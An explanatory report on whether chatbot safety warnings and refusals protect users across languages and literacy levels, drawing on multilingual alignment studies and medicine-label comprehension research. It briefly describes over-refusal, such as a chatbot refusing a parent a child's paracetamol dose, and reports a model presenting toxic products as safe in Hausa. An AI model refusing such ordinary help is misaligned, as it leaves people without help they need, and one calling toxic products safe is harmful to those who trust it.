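# Whether AI safety warnings and refusals work across languages and literacy levels

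## Warnings, disclaimers and refusals, and whom they protect

AI chatbots answer questions about medicines, symptoms and other matters where a wrong answer can injure somebody. Their developers try to limit that danger by training the chatbots to warn users, refer them to a professional or decline to answer. Most of the work behind these protections has been in English. Whether they still work for someone who writes in another language, or who reads with difficulty in any language, depends on the user as well as the software, because a user can skip a warning, misread it, disbelieve it or be unable to act on it. Researchers have spent decades testing whether real people understand medicine labels, but chatbot researchers have mostly tested the chatbots rather than whether users understand their warnings.

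Consider a parent in northern Nigeria whose small child has a fever. The parent reads little, and so dictates a question to a chatbot in Hausa, a West African language: how much paracetamol (acetaminophen, in the United States) may the child have? The reply might contain any of these, alone or together:

- A warning, which tells the reader of a specific danger and, if it is a good one, what to do about it: "Too much paracetamol can destroy a child's liver. If your child has swallowed too much, go to a hospital now, even if the child seems well."
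- A disclaimer, which states the limits of the source: "I am not a doctor, and this may be inaccurate."
- A referral, which is advice to consult someone else: "Ask a pharmacist or a health worker before you give it."
- A refusal, which withholds the help the user asked for, with or without an explanation: "I can't give medicine doses for children."

Of these safety messages, only the warning tells the parent anything about paracetamol. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, reviewed two decades of experiments on labels and signs and listed the parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER to catch the eye, a description of the hazard, its consequences, and directions for avoiding it. They recommend explicit wording, so a chemical label should warn of severe lung injury and not merely mention that the user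 could get hurt. A disclaimer doesn't include a hazard, consequence or direction, so a parent who understands it perfectly still doesn't know that paracetamol can harm the liver. A referral gives a direction but usually leaves out the reason.

After the refusal, the parent still doesn't know how much syrup to give the sick child. Manufacturers print children's doses on the packet, so this looks like what researchers call over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

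### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns language by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text. Safety training then teaches it which requests to refuse and when to add a warning, which the first stage does not reliably do.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples that pair a request with a good reply, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. Trainers then take two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Some developers first use such comparisons to train a second model that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation,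 trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a scoring model.

All of this requires examples that people have written, compared or checked, and those examples are overwhelmingly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets in which 113, or 78.5%, were English-only. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, which is also a major language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), some of whom also ran the Hausa study, point out in their systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, that most methods depend on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages.

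The workaround is to translate English safety examples. For their Hausa experiments, Lemofouet and colleagues ran 10,000 examples through Google Translate, and people then corrected 3,000 of them. The corrections included restoring harmful wording that the machine translation had softened. Some of the caution a model learns from mainly English examples does transfer to other languages, but unevenly. Several studies have found a refusal gap, a difference between how often a model refuses harmful requests in English and in another language.

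### Protecting the user and protecting everyone else

Suppose a different user asks, also in Hausa, how to build a bomb. The refusal protects bystanders, and it works as long as the reply leaves out the instructions. The user doesn't have to read, understand or agree with the explanation, so the refusal would work even in garbled Hausa.

In the paracetamol case, by contrast, a warning works only if the parent understands it and acts on it. The child is the one in danger, but the parent wants the child safe, so protecting the user here includes protecting the people in the user's care. Every warning and every referral depends on the user understanding and acting on it. A warning in garbled Hausa would be useless, or worse than useless if the parent guessed at its meaning.

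Some refusals both withhold dangerous information and direct the person to help. If a person in despair asks which dose of a drug is lethal, withholding the dose protects them a little even if they don't understand the rest of the reply, but a helpline number protects them only if they can read it and call it.

The distinction matters for reading the research because the most common measurement, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, doesn't capture it. Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful Hausa requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, before any Hausa safety training, and it refused all of them. Google's Gemini, used as a judge model (an AI model that grades other models' answers), then rated the language of those refusals, putting 96.2% in the lowest of three grades and 0.4% in the highest. The researchers also examined the replies themselves and found that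 the model often failed to engage with the Hausa request at all. They concluded that it got a perfect score mostly because its Hausa was too weak to produce anything harmful.

The experiment shows that a model can score 100% on refusals while writing almost nothing a reader could use. This hardly matters when the request is about a bomb, but a frightened parent needs a reply they can use, and a single refusal rate covers both cases. The study's six categories of harm put violence, hate speech and crime alongside drugs and psychological harm, where the person most at risk is often the one asking. The quality ratings need some caution because they come from Gemini rather than Hausa readers, and a seven-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what the leading chatbots do today.

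### Who the readers are

Three groups of people come up repeatedly in this research, and they overlap less than one might expect.

The first group is speakers of low-resource languages, a term with no agreed definition. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers that used the term and found definitions based on politics and money, the availability of speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in the technology. Lack of data was the most common criterion. Here, the term means a language with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Hausa is low-resource in this sense despite its many speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues put the number at more than 200 million, and even half that would make it one of Africa's largest languages.

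*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is still the standard reference for a global count of languages by available data. It sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages in each language. The bottom class, which had almost no data, held 2,191 languages with about a billion speakers. The bottom three classes together held about 2.3 billion speakers. The top class held seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. The figures are six years old and Wikipedia is a rough proxy for training text, so they are a better guide to the overall distribution than to any one language's position today.

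The US government uses the term "limited English proficiency" for people whose primary language is not English and who have a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand it. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) counts 27.3 million of them in 2023, or 9% of everyone aged five and over. In newer census data from USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, 74.2 million people spoke another language at home in 2025 and 63.1% of them said they spoke English "very well", which leaves a similar number, about 27.4 million, who did not. Although the definition includes reading, these surveys don't test it. The Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024* notes that respondents rate their own spoken English, and that even an answer of "well" puts a person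 in the limited group. The count therefore presumably includes some people who can read an English medicine label without trouble and excludes some who speak English very well but have trouble reading one.

Low literacy means a limited ability to read and use written text, and estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the threshold used. UNESCO sets a low one, counting as literate anyone aged 15 or over who can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. By that definition, 88% of the world's adults were literate in 2024, and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) puts the number who are not literate at 739 million, and UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* adds that two-thirds of them are women. But meeting UNESCO's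 definition is weak evidence that someone can understand an AI safety warning, since it does not show whether they can read health instructions, as Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) points out.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests adults aged 16 to 65 on real reading tasks. Its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 26% of them, on average across the participating members, scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), people at Level 1 can manage short texts and lists when the information is clearly marked, and people below it can at best follow short, simple sentences. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts the share who score that low in literacy or numeracy, or both, at 31%, ranging from 13% in Japan to 61%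 in Chile. Numeracy matters because adults at this level typically struggle with whole-number sums and common measures, and working out a child's dose in millilitres of syrup involves both. US studies of medicine labels mostly use a different threshold, reading at or below sixth-grade level.

These populations shouldn't be added together, because they need different kinds of help. In the same survey, the OECD gave a short interview, in 43 languages, to people who couldn't take the main test because of a language barrier. Among them, 91% were born abroad and 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. Someone with that education might only need a warning in the right language, whereas the parent in northern Nigeria might be unable to read even a flawless Hausa warning.

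### From a warning on the screen to a safe child

The case for relying on chatbot warnings and referrals, once spelled out, has four premises:

1. The protection appears in the user's language.
2. The user notices it and understands it.
3. It changes what the user does.
4. The user can reach the help it points to.

Therefore the user is protected.

A safety measure protects users only if they receive it, understand it, act on it and can reach the help. The share of users protected is therefore the product of the shares who pass each step, counted among those who passed the previous one. If 80% passed at each step (an invented number), only about 41% would pass all four. This average can hide greater risk for some people, because the failures are unlikely to be random. Someone who speaks a low-resource language, reads little and lives far from a clinic may be at risk at every step.

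The argument also assumes that the content is correct. A clear, well-understood warning that gives the wrong dose would be dangerous. Not every case needs all four premises. "Wait at least four hours before the next dose" doesn't refer the parent elsewhere, so the fourth premise isn't needed. The bomb request needs only the first.

Most of the chain comes from research on warnings. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must attend to it, comprehend it, reconcile it with existing attitudes and beliefs, and feel motivated before any behaviour follows. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) divide attention into two steps, switching attention to the warning and holding it there long enough to extract the information. A blockage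 at any stage can stop the message from going further.

| Premise | Stages in the C-HIP model | How it could fail for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| The protection appears | Source, channel | The Hausa reply gives a dose and no warning |
| The user notices and understands it | Attention, comprehension | The parent hears the dose and stops listening |
| It changes what the user does | Attitudes and beliefs, motivation, behaviour | A neighbour's advice to double the dose seems more trustworthy |
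| The user can reach the help | None | The nearest pharmacist is a day's travel away |

Wogalter's model was developed around labels and signs, where the manufacturer sets the wording once and every buyer sees the same thing. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so researchers have to measure whether a warning appears at all in each language. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, collected Hausa conversations in which an openly available OpenAI model presented toxic local products as safe for people. Unlike a printed label, though, a chatbot can explain a word when a user asks what it means.

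Label research is strongest on comprehension, and it has repeatedly found that people with low literacy understand medicine labels less well. Wogalter and colleagues define comprehension as understanding the meaning the warning was designed to convey, so a parent who is confident but wrong about that meaning has not comprehended the warning. They say that ease of comprehension matters most for people who cannot read or may not know the language of the text, and they recommend pictures for them.

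The C-HIP model ends at behaviour, so it doesn't cover whether the parent who goes looking for a pharmacist finds one. If there is none, the referral is useless. Even in the United States, where patients have a legal right to an interpreter, KFF found that 48% of adults with limited English proficiency had faced a language barrier in health care within three years. The barrier made it hard for 25% to make an appointment and for 27% to fill a prescription or understand how to use it.

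## How literacy affects the understanding of medicine warnings

A parent who receives a warning in the right language still has to understand it. Medicine labels are useful for studying this step because researchers have shown the same few words to people with different reading levels and recorded how each person interpreted them. These tests produce a comprehension rate, the share of people who get the meaning right. A readability score is instead calculated from the text alone, usually from sentence length and word length or rarity.

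Readability scores can identify some of the worst wording in medicine warnings, but a warning can score very well even when hardly any weak readers understand it. A developer could cheaply score every reply a chatbot writes, whereas measuring comprehension requires recruiting people, as regulators ask some drug companies to do. Chatbot developers could skip that step only if the scores predicted comprehension well.

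### Eight warnings at a Louisiana clinic

In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) tested whether patients could interpret eight common warning labels that US pharmacies stick on prescription bottles. They chose the labels after interviewing nine pharmacists and five primary care doctors. In July 2003, they showed full-size colour copies to 251 adults at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport. For each label, a research assistant asked, "What does this label mean to you?" and wrote down the answer word for word.

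An answer counted as correct only if it covered every part of the message. A second assistant, who knew nothing about the patients, scored all 2,008 answers independently. A panel of three physicians, a psychologist and a pharmacist decided the 317 answers that the assistants could not settle. They voted by majority, without knowing how well each patient read. Blinding matters because a scorer who knew that a patient read poorly might be quicker to mark a vague answer wrong. The patients took a literacy test, the REALM, only after they had interpreted the labels. In this test, people read 66 health-related words aloud, and their score is converted to a US school grade.

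The table shows the share of each group who interpreted each label correctly. The Lexile grade is a readability score based on sentence length and how often the words occur in popular literature. The two longest labels are shortened, and the last row is a simple average across the eight labels.

| Label | Lexile grade | Reads at 6th grade or below (74 people) | 7th to 8th grade (78) | 9th grade or above (99) |
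|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | Beginning reader | 78.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| For external use only | Below 1st | 8.1% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| Medication should be taken with plenty of water | 4th | 36.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 5th | 46.0% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 7th | 8.1% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 8th | 41.9% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
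| Do not take dairy products, antacids, or iron preparations within 1 hour… | 10th | 0.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to direct and/or artificial sunlight… | 12th | 4.1% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Average | | 27.9% | 54.2% | 54.8% |

Davis and colleagues compared the low-literacy patients with the best readers and got an odds ratio of 3.4 for misinterpretation (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.9), after adjusting for age, sex, race, number of medicines and the difficulty of the text. Their abstract describes low-literacy patients as "3.4 times less likely" to interpret the labels correctly, which readers could take to mean that these patients got about a third as many labels right. On the averages in the table, they got about half as many right (28% against 55%), and their probability of a wrong answer was only 1.6 times as high (72% against 45%). The odds ratio is larger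 because odds are wrong answers divided by right ones. The odds were about 2.6 for the low-literacy patients (72/28) and 0.8 for the best readers (45/55), which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1.

The gap also varied widely between labels. The groups hardly differed on "Take with food", but the best readers were ahead by 70 percentage points on "For external use only". That label accounts for about a third of the total difference between the two groups. People reading at seventh- or eighth-grade level did about as well as the best readers, so the difficulty with these labels was concentrated among people reading at sixth-grade level or below.

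Some labels were too difficult for nearly all patients. Even among the best readers, only 14.1% correctly interpreted the warning about dairy products, antacids and iron. Strict scoring partly explains the low rate, since a patient who mentioned milk but forgot antacids got no credit. However, a patient who forgets the antacids may well take one with the medicine.

### Two readability formulas and one short label

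Davis and colleagues found that, overall, people misinterpreted harder labels more often. The odds of misinterpretation were 12.9 times as high for labels with a Lexile grade of eighth or above as for labels at third grade or below, and they suggested that health information should score below sixth-grade level. But each band of difficulty contained only two labels, and both labels in the top band packed several conditions into one sentence, so the result doesn't show whether the mistakes came from hard words or from having too much to remember.

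"For external use only" had a Lexile score below first grade, well within the recommended limit, but about 92% of the low-literacy patients misinterpreted it.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a very different score. It comes from Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, a study for the US Navy. They tested 531 naval trainees on 18 passages from training manuals, with every fifth word blanked out. A passage got the grade level at which half the readers could fill in at least 35% of the blanks. The researchers then worked out which combination of sentence length and word length best reproduced those grades:

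Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"For external use only" has four words and seven syllables. Treated as one sentence, it scores 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × (7 ÷ 4) − 15.59, or about 6.6, a sixth-grade text. "Take with food" has three words of one syllable each and scores −2.6. That is close to the lowest score the formula can produce, −3.4, according to Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests*. The same sum for three more of the labels gives this comparison:

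| Label | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Lexile grade | Correct, low-literacy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | −2.6 | Beginning reader | 78.4% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 0.6 | 5th | 46.0% |
| For external use only | 6.6 | Below 1st | 8.1% |
| Medication should be taken with plenty of water | 8.2 | 4th | 36.5% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 12.8 | 8th | 41.9% |

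Both readability formulas rate "Take with food" as easy. Their ratings of "For external use only" differ by about six grades, and neither ranks it as the hardest of these five warnings, although patients understood it least. Flesch-Kincaid rates the alcohol warning at a twelfth-grade level, yet five times as many low-literacy patients understood it as understood "For external use only".

One likely reason is that "For external use only" names no action, so the reader has to infer one (put this on your skin, don't swallow it). The other four labels name something to do or not do (eat, chew, drink). Davis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, along with the unfamiliar wording, but a single label can't show which matters more. Neither formula measures whether a text names an action, so neither could have detected this problem.

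Readability formulas also don't measure which action a label describes. If one label were rearranged to read "Chew or crush, do not swallow whole", patients who followed it would take the medicine in the dangerous way. Its Flesch-Kincaid score would still be 0.6, because the words and syllables are the same, and the inputs to its Lexile score wouldn't change either.

The Navy formula was not meant for text as short as a four-word label. Its test passages averaged 170 words. Kincaid and colleagues warned that readability formulas are "only accurate to within one grade level", but the new formula missed the tested difficulty by more than that on 13 of their own 18 passages. It rated a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3 and one on rope at 11.8, while the grades based on the trainees' results were 5.8 and 16.1.

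A chatbot's reply is closer to the length the formula was built for, but the formula averages over the whole text, so one confusing warning in an otherwise simple reply barely changes the score. A disclaimer that gives the reader nothing to act on can also score well. For example, "I am not a doctor, and this may be inaccurate" scores at grade 4.8, below the sixth-grade limit.

### How patients misread the labels

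*Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examines the wrong answers patients gave. Its 74 patients are the low-literacy group among the 251 people in the study above, interviewed at the same clinic in the same month about the same eight labels. The two papers' counts differ by one patient on a few labels. Because the paper analyzes the same interviews in more detail, it shouldn't count as a second confirmation that low literacy impairs comprehension.

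None of the 28 patients who read at third-grade level or below understood the label "For external use only", and only 7 of the 46 at fourth- to sixth-grade level did. Several patients took it to mean "use extreme caution". Wolf and colleagues think these readers recognised the first few letters of "external" and guessed the rest.

Other patients picked out one or two words they knew and built a meaning around them. As a result, some reversed the instruction "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole", answering "do not swallow whole" or "chew it up so it will dissolve". Wolf and colleagues point out that crushing a long-acting blood pressure tablet intensifies the dose and could cause a sudden drop in blood pressure. A patient who made this mistake would be worse off than one who had ignored the label.

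Patients tended to miss the later parts of long instructions. They interpreted "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date)" as "put in refrigerator", and the picture on that label showed only a refrigerator, which illustrated just the first step. They took the sunlight warning as storage advice, "don't leave medicine in the sun", and some took the alcohol warning as advice not to drink and drive.

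Thirty-one of the 74 patients saw meanings in the labels' colours that nobody had intended. They read the labels like traffic lights, with red for danger and yellow for caution, and treated blue, white and green labels as only recommendations. Adding coloured boxes or warning symbols to a chatbot's replies could cause the same problem.

These mistakes need different fixes. Someone who doesn't understand "external" needs a different word, while someone who remembers only the instruction to refrigerate the medicine needs fewer instructions at once. A comprehension rate doesn't distinguish between these readers, which is a good reason to record what people answer.

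### What happened when researchers rewrote the labels

Michael Wolf, a health literacy researcher at Northwestern University, later led a trial of simpler warning labels, published in 2010. The university's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* describes how the team worked with patients and graphic designers. "For external use only" became "Use only on your skin", which names a body part in familiar words. The researchers assigned 500 patients in Chicago and Shreveport to one of three versions of nine warnings: the standard labels, plain-language text, or plain-language text with new icons.

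Patients interpreted 80% of the standard labels correctly, compared with 91% of those in plain wording and 92% of those with plain wording and icons. Plain wording removed about half the errors, a large gain for a small change. Adding icons made almost no difference for the patients as a whole.

Low-literacy patients were an exception. Adding icons to the plain text roughly tripled their odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 3.22, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 7.50), according to *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review by Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021). The review reports no clear benefit for this group from the plain text alone. The icon result is the trial's most relevant finding for users who read poorly, but its confidence interval is wide because the group was small. About a fifth of the patients had low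 literacy, so only about 33 of them saw each version of the labels.

Patients understood the standard labels far more often in this trial than in the 2003 interviews, where the average across all patients works out at about 47%. The two rates aren't comparable, because the trial used different warnings and fewer of its patients had low literacy. Similarly, a claim that "80% of users understood the warning" means little without knowing how the warning was worded, who read it and how their answers were scored.

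Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of drug labels, counting the two 2006 papers from Shreveport separately. Plain words, numerals, exact times of day and the patient's own language tended to help comprehension, while jargon, abbreviations and several steps on one line tended to hurt it. Of the seven studies that tested an improved label against a standard one, four found better comprehension and three found no effect. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results, and most tested several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one change contributes.

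The best-supported advice is to specify the time of day for each dose. In one experiment in the review, patients correctly interpreted 89% of instructions that named periods such as morning and evening, compared with 61% of those that gave a number of times a day and 53% of those that gave hourly intervals. But in another study, of liquid medicine for children, about 37% of participants described the dosing correctly whether the instruction was "every 12 hours" or "at 7 am and 7 pm".

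An experiment with a painkiller label comes closest to the paracetamol warning. The researchers split the usual "as needed" instruction into separate lines headed Take, Wait and Stop, and asked 87 adults to show with beads when they would take each dose. With the new label, 14.0% went over the daily limit of six pills, compared with 31.8% with the standard one. But the new label did not improve spacing. With it, 23.3% of people placed doses less than four hours apart, compared with 20.5% with the standard label.

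### Does the effect appear everywhere?

Five studies in the review compared people with different levels of health literacy, meaning the ability to find, understand and use health information. In all five, people with adequate health literacy understood labels better than people with limited health literacy. Two studies found that people between these levels did worse than the adequate group, and three found no difference.

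For *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 375 adults in and around Seoul, South Korea. Participants said they did not know the meaning of 20% of the 100 most common words on non-prescription drug labels. Those with adequate health literacy had a misunderstanding score 18 points lower on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for age, education and other factors.

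This support is weaker than it sounds because participants rated their own knowledge on both measures. They said whether they understood 66 medical words for the health literacy test and 100 more for the label test, so someone modest about their vocabulary would score low on both. When Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with right answers, people got about 9% of the prescription instructions wrong. After the same adjustments, health literacy made no clear difference, but being 55 or over and having less education did.

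The Korean result doesn't overturn the American ones. About 71% of the Korean participants had a college education, so the sample probably included few people who read as poorly as the Shreveport group. Only 9% of answers were wrong, so any difference between literacy groups would also have been hard to detect. The result suggests that differences in health literacy can matter much less when a label is simple enough or its readers are educated enough.

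People in the Korean survey also reported reading, on average, 84% of the information on uses and dosage on each label but only 54% of the cautions and warnings. Those with inadequate health literacy reported reading 48% of the cautions and warnings. Many people never reach the warning at home, but comprehension tests don't measure this because an interviewer shows them the label and asks about it.

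### When pictures help and when they mislead

The evidence is mixed on whether pictures help people who can't read a warning, though researchers who study warnings recommend them.

Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, showed 130 patients in Toronto five labels, first as plain text and then with the small illustrations that pharmacies normally used. Everyone understood the three simplest labels with or without illustrations. On the two harder ones, the illustrations improved the answers of 5% to 7% of patients and worsened those of 7% to 9%. Most of those who did worse had focused on the picture and left out the rest of the label. For instance, they would mention the drowsiness shown in the picture but not the warning about alcohol. Only 6 of the 130 patients read at sixth-grade level or below, so we can't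 tell from this study whether pictures help people with low literacy.

Wolf and colleagues asked patients with low literacy in Shreveport what the pictures on medicine warning labels meant. For the picture on "For external use only", their answers included "radioactive" and "chills or shaking". One patient thought the picture beside "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" showed someone who had swallowed a nickel.

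Even well-educated people can misread a pictogram. Almost half of the Korean participants (48.8%) misunderstood the one for "may cause bleeding", which showed a drop of blood under a nose. Many thought it meant the medicine should go into the nose. But 99% understood the pictogram for "do not take if pregnant or planning pregnancy".

*Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, a systematic review, describes a 2013 experiment that found a similar pattern when people guessed the meaning of medicine pictograms. The pictogram for "do not take if pregnant" scored highest, at 87.5, and the one for "take 3 times a day with meals" scored lowest, at 34.4.

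This is probably because some messages are easier to draw than others. A pregnant woman is a recognisable shape, and a line through her is a familiar sign. "May", "cause" and schedules are much harder to draw, so viewers have to infer them. Design matters even for an easy subject. Wolf told Northwestern University that one widely used pregnancy icon looked like an olive, and the team replaced it with a silhouette of a visibly pregnant woman.

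The successful icons in the 2010 trial were also the ones that designers had developed with patients and paired with plain text. Maghroudi and colleagues describe another experiment with that combination, in which 132 women interpreted a warning about harm to an unborn baby. Comprehension was 94% for simplified text with an icon, 79% for simplified text alone and 76% for the standard label. This evidence supports pairing tested icons with simple text. It gives little support to adding a stock warning icon to a chatbot's reply to reach people who can't read the text.

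### Could poor eyesight or cognition explain the results?

People who read poorly may also have poor eyesight or trouble with memory and reasoning, which could explain why they misunderstand medicine labels. MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension* reports that Dean Schillinger, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raised this objection in an editorial about another 2006 study led by Davis. That study tested dosage instructions on 395 patients, and Schillinger argued that it had not accounted for eyesight or cognitive function. The objection applies equally to the study of warning labels, which excluded 12 people who reported impaired vision but did not adjust for eyesight or cognition in its analysis.

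Mullen (2015) tested people's vision, measured their health literacy and gave them hypothetical scenarios about taking non-prescription paracetamol. Poor vision and limited health literacy were each independently associated with misuse in these scenarios, and people with limited health literacy had about four times the odds of misusing the medicine. Mullen did not check whether participants normally wore glasses, so some of the vision results may reflect people not wearing their usual glasses.

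The Shreveport results also count against poor eyesight as the main cause. The low-literacy patients looked at all the labels at actual size, yet 78% of them understood "Take with food" and only 8% understood "For external use only", a gap that small print alone wouldn't produce.

Cognition is harder to separate from health literacy. In the Dutch study *Health literacy among older adults is associated with their 10-years' cognitive functioning*, participants whose overall cognitive functioning was one standard deviation higher had about half the odds of low health literacy (odds ratio 0.51), even after adjustment for education. This may be partly because the tests overlap. *Role of cognitive ability in the association between functional health literacy* notes that people need reasoning and processing capacity to complete a health literacy test. Adjusting for cognition would therefore remove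 some of what researchers are trying to measure.

Whether the cause is reading, eyesight or memory hardly matters for predicting who will misunderstand a warning. Schillinger similarly said that the objection did not weaken the conclusion that many patients can't understand their labels. But the cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A chatbot that reads its warning aloud could help someone who sees or reads poorly, but someone who struggles to hold three conditions in mind would probably find a long spoken warning even harder to follow than a written one.

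### Saying what a label means and following it

Almost all of these studies measured interpretation, but a patient who gives the right meaning in an interview may still take the medicine wrongly at home. In the study of 395 patients, 70.7% of those with low literacy could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could count out a day's supply using candy pills, according to Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*. The most common mistake was to count out two pills instead of four.

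So asking people to explain a warning in their own words, as the Shreveport study did, probably overstates how many could act on it. Even the candy test happened in a clinic, with somebody watching. Maghroudi and colleagues suspect that tests with hypothetical labels miss some of the errors people make with their own medicines, especially when they take several. Such tests could also overstate errors, because a patient who has taken a tablet every morning for years, or who has a pharmacist to explain it, may not need the label at all.

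Some evidence links misunderstood labels to real harm. In his editorial, Schillinger cited research on patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In that research, misunderstanding one's own prescription label was associated with both limited literacy and unsafe results from the treatment. This is a correlation, and a doctor's explanation or a patient's general health could account for part of it.

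The more direct test is a 2016 trial summarised by Maghroudi and colleagues. Researchers gave 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure either standard or redesigned labels for their own medicines and followed them for nine months. At the end, 85.9% of patients with redesigned labels could correctly report how to take their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with standard labels. But across all patients, the redesigned labels did not improve adherence (taking medicines as prescribed).

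Patients with low health literacy may have been an exception. Their odds of adherence, measured by pill counts at nine months, were about five times as high with the redesigned labels, but the confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 22.37, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. The improvement in correct use was smaller and statistically uncertain for Spanish speakers (odds ratio 1.19, against 2.21 for English speakers). The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the trial doesn't establish that the labels worked less well in Spanish.

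## How translation changes what a warning says

Someone who can't read English gains nothing from plainer English wording unless somebody translates it. A translated warning might meet any of these standards:

- Same words: each word of the original has its dictionary counterpart in the translation.
- Same meaning: a reader of the translation learns the same facts and instructions as a reader of the original.
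- Same action: a reader of the translation does what a reader who understood the original would do.

A literal translation can weaken a warning. US weather alerts usually translate "warning" into Spanish as "aviso", its dictionary counterpart, but "aviso" sounds more like advice. Even an accurate translation may not lead people to do the right thing. "Take with water, not with milk" is easy to translate faithfully, but someone could follow it literally and still take the tablet with yogurt. Fewer than a quarter of participants correctly interpreted that instruction in a 2014 Dutch survey by Koster and colleagues, described in a review by Maghroudi and colleagues. The survey included 691 first-generation immigrants from the Antilles, Iran and Turkey. The review recommends telling people to avoid dairy products.

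A faithful translation also keeps the faults of the original. Most of the low-literacy patients in Shreveport misread "For external use only", and an exact Spanish translation might be no clearer. The Spanish for "Use only on your skin" would depart from the original words but probably help more patients.

### "Once a day" in the Bronx

For *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, Sharif and Tse (2010) surveyed 286 pharmacies in the Bronx, New York City, where 44% of people spoke Spanish. About three-quarters of the pharmacies offered labels in Spanish. Of those, nearly 90% used computer programs to translate them and only 3% used professional interpreters, according to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*. The researchers also examined 76 labels from 13 of the 14 programs that pharmacists had named. Half of the labels had errors: 32 were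 incompletely translated, and six had major spelling or grammatical mistakes. Pharmacy Times reports that 43% of the labels mixed Spanish and English.

The worst example is the word "once", which the programs left in English, according to Pharmacy Times. "Once" is also the Spanish word for eleven. Some summaries of the study wrongly say that a program mistranslated "once a day" as "eleven times a day". In one documented case, a man who should have taken each of his two blood pressure medicines once a day took 11 pills of each. An all-English label might have been safer for him, because he would have known that he couldn't read it.

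Another label had "by the little" instead of "by mouth", probably because a one-letter slip in "por la boca" changed "boca" (mouth) to "poca" (little). A spelling checker would miss this because both are real words.

These programs are at least 16 years old, and a current language model is unlikely to get "once" wrong. Weak checking is harder to fix with better software. Nearly all the pharmacies told Sharif and Tse that a pharmacist checked the printed labels, but most of those pharmacists weren't fluent in Spanish.

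Alburikan and colleagues (2018), whose study is included in the review by Maghroudi and colleagues, asked 511 patients in Saudi Arabia how they would take commonly prescribed medicines. The labels were in Arabic, with numbers in English. Misunderstanding was more common among patients with limited health literacy (59.5%) than among those with good health literacy (36.0%). The researchers attributed the misunderstanding to the mixture of languages, complicated instructions and unclear dosing intervals.

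Using Western digits on Arabic labels could plausibly do harm. The Arabic digit for five (٥) is a small circle, so someone who knows only Arabic digits could read a Western "10" as 15. But the study had no all-Arabic labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the confusion came from the numbers. Studies of all-English labels have found similar gaps between literacy groups.

### Do labels in the patient's own language help?

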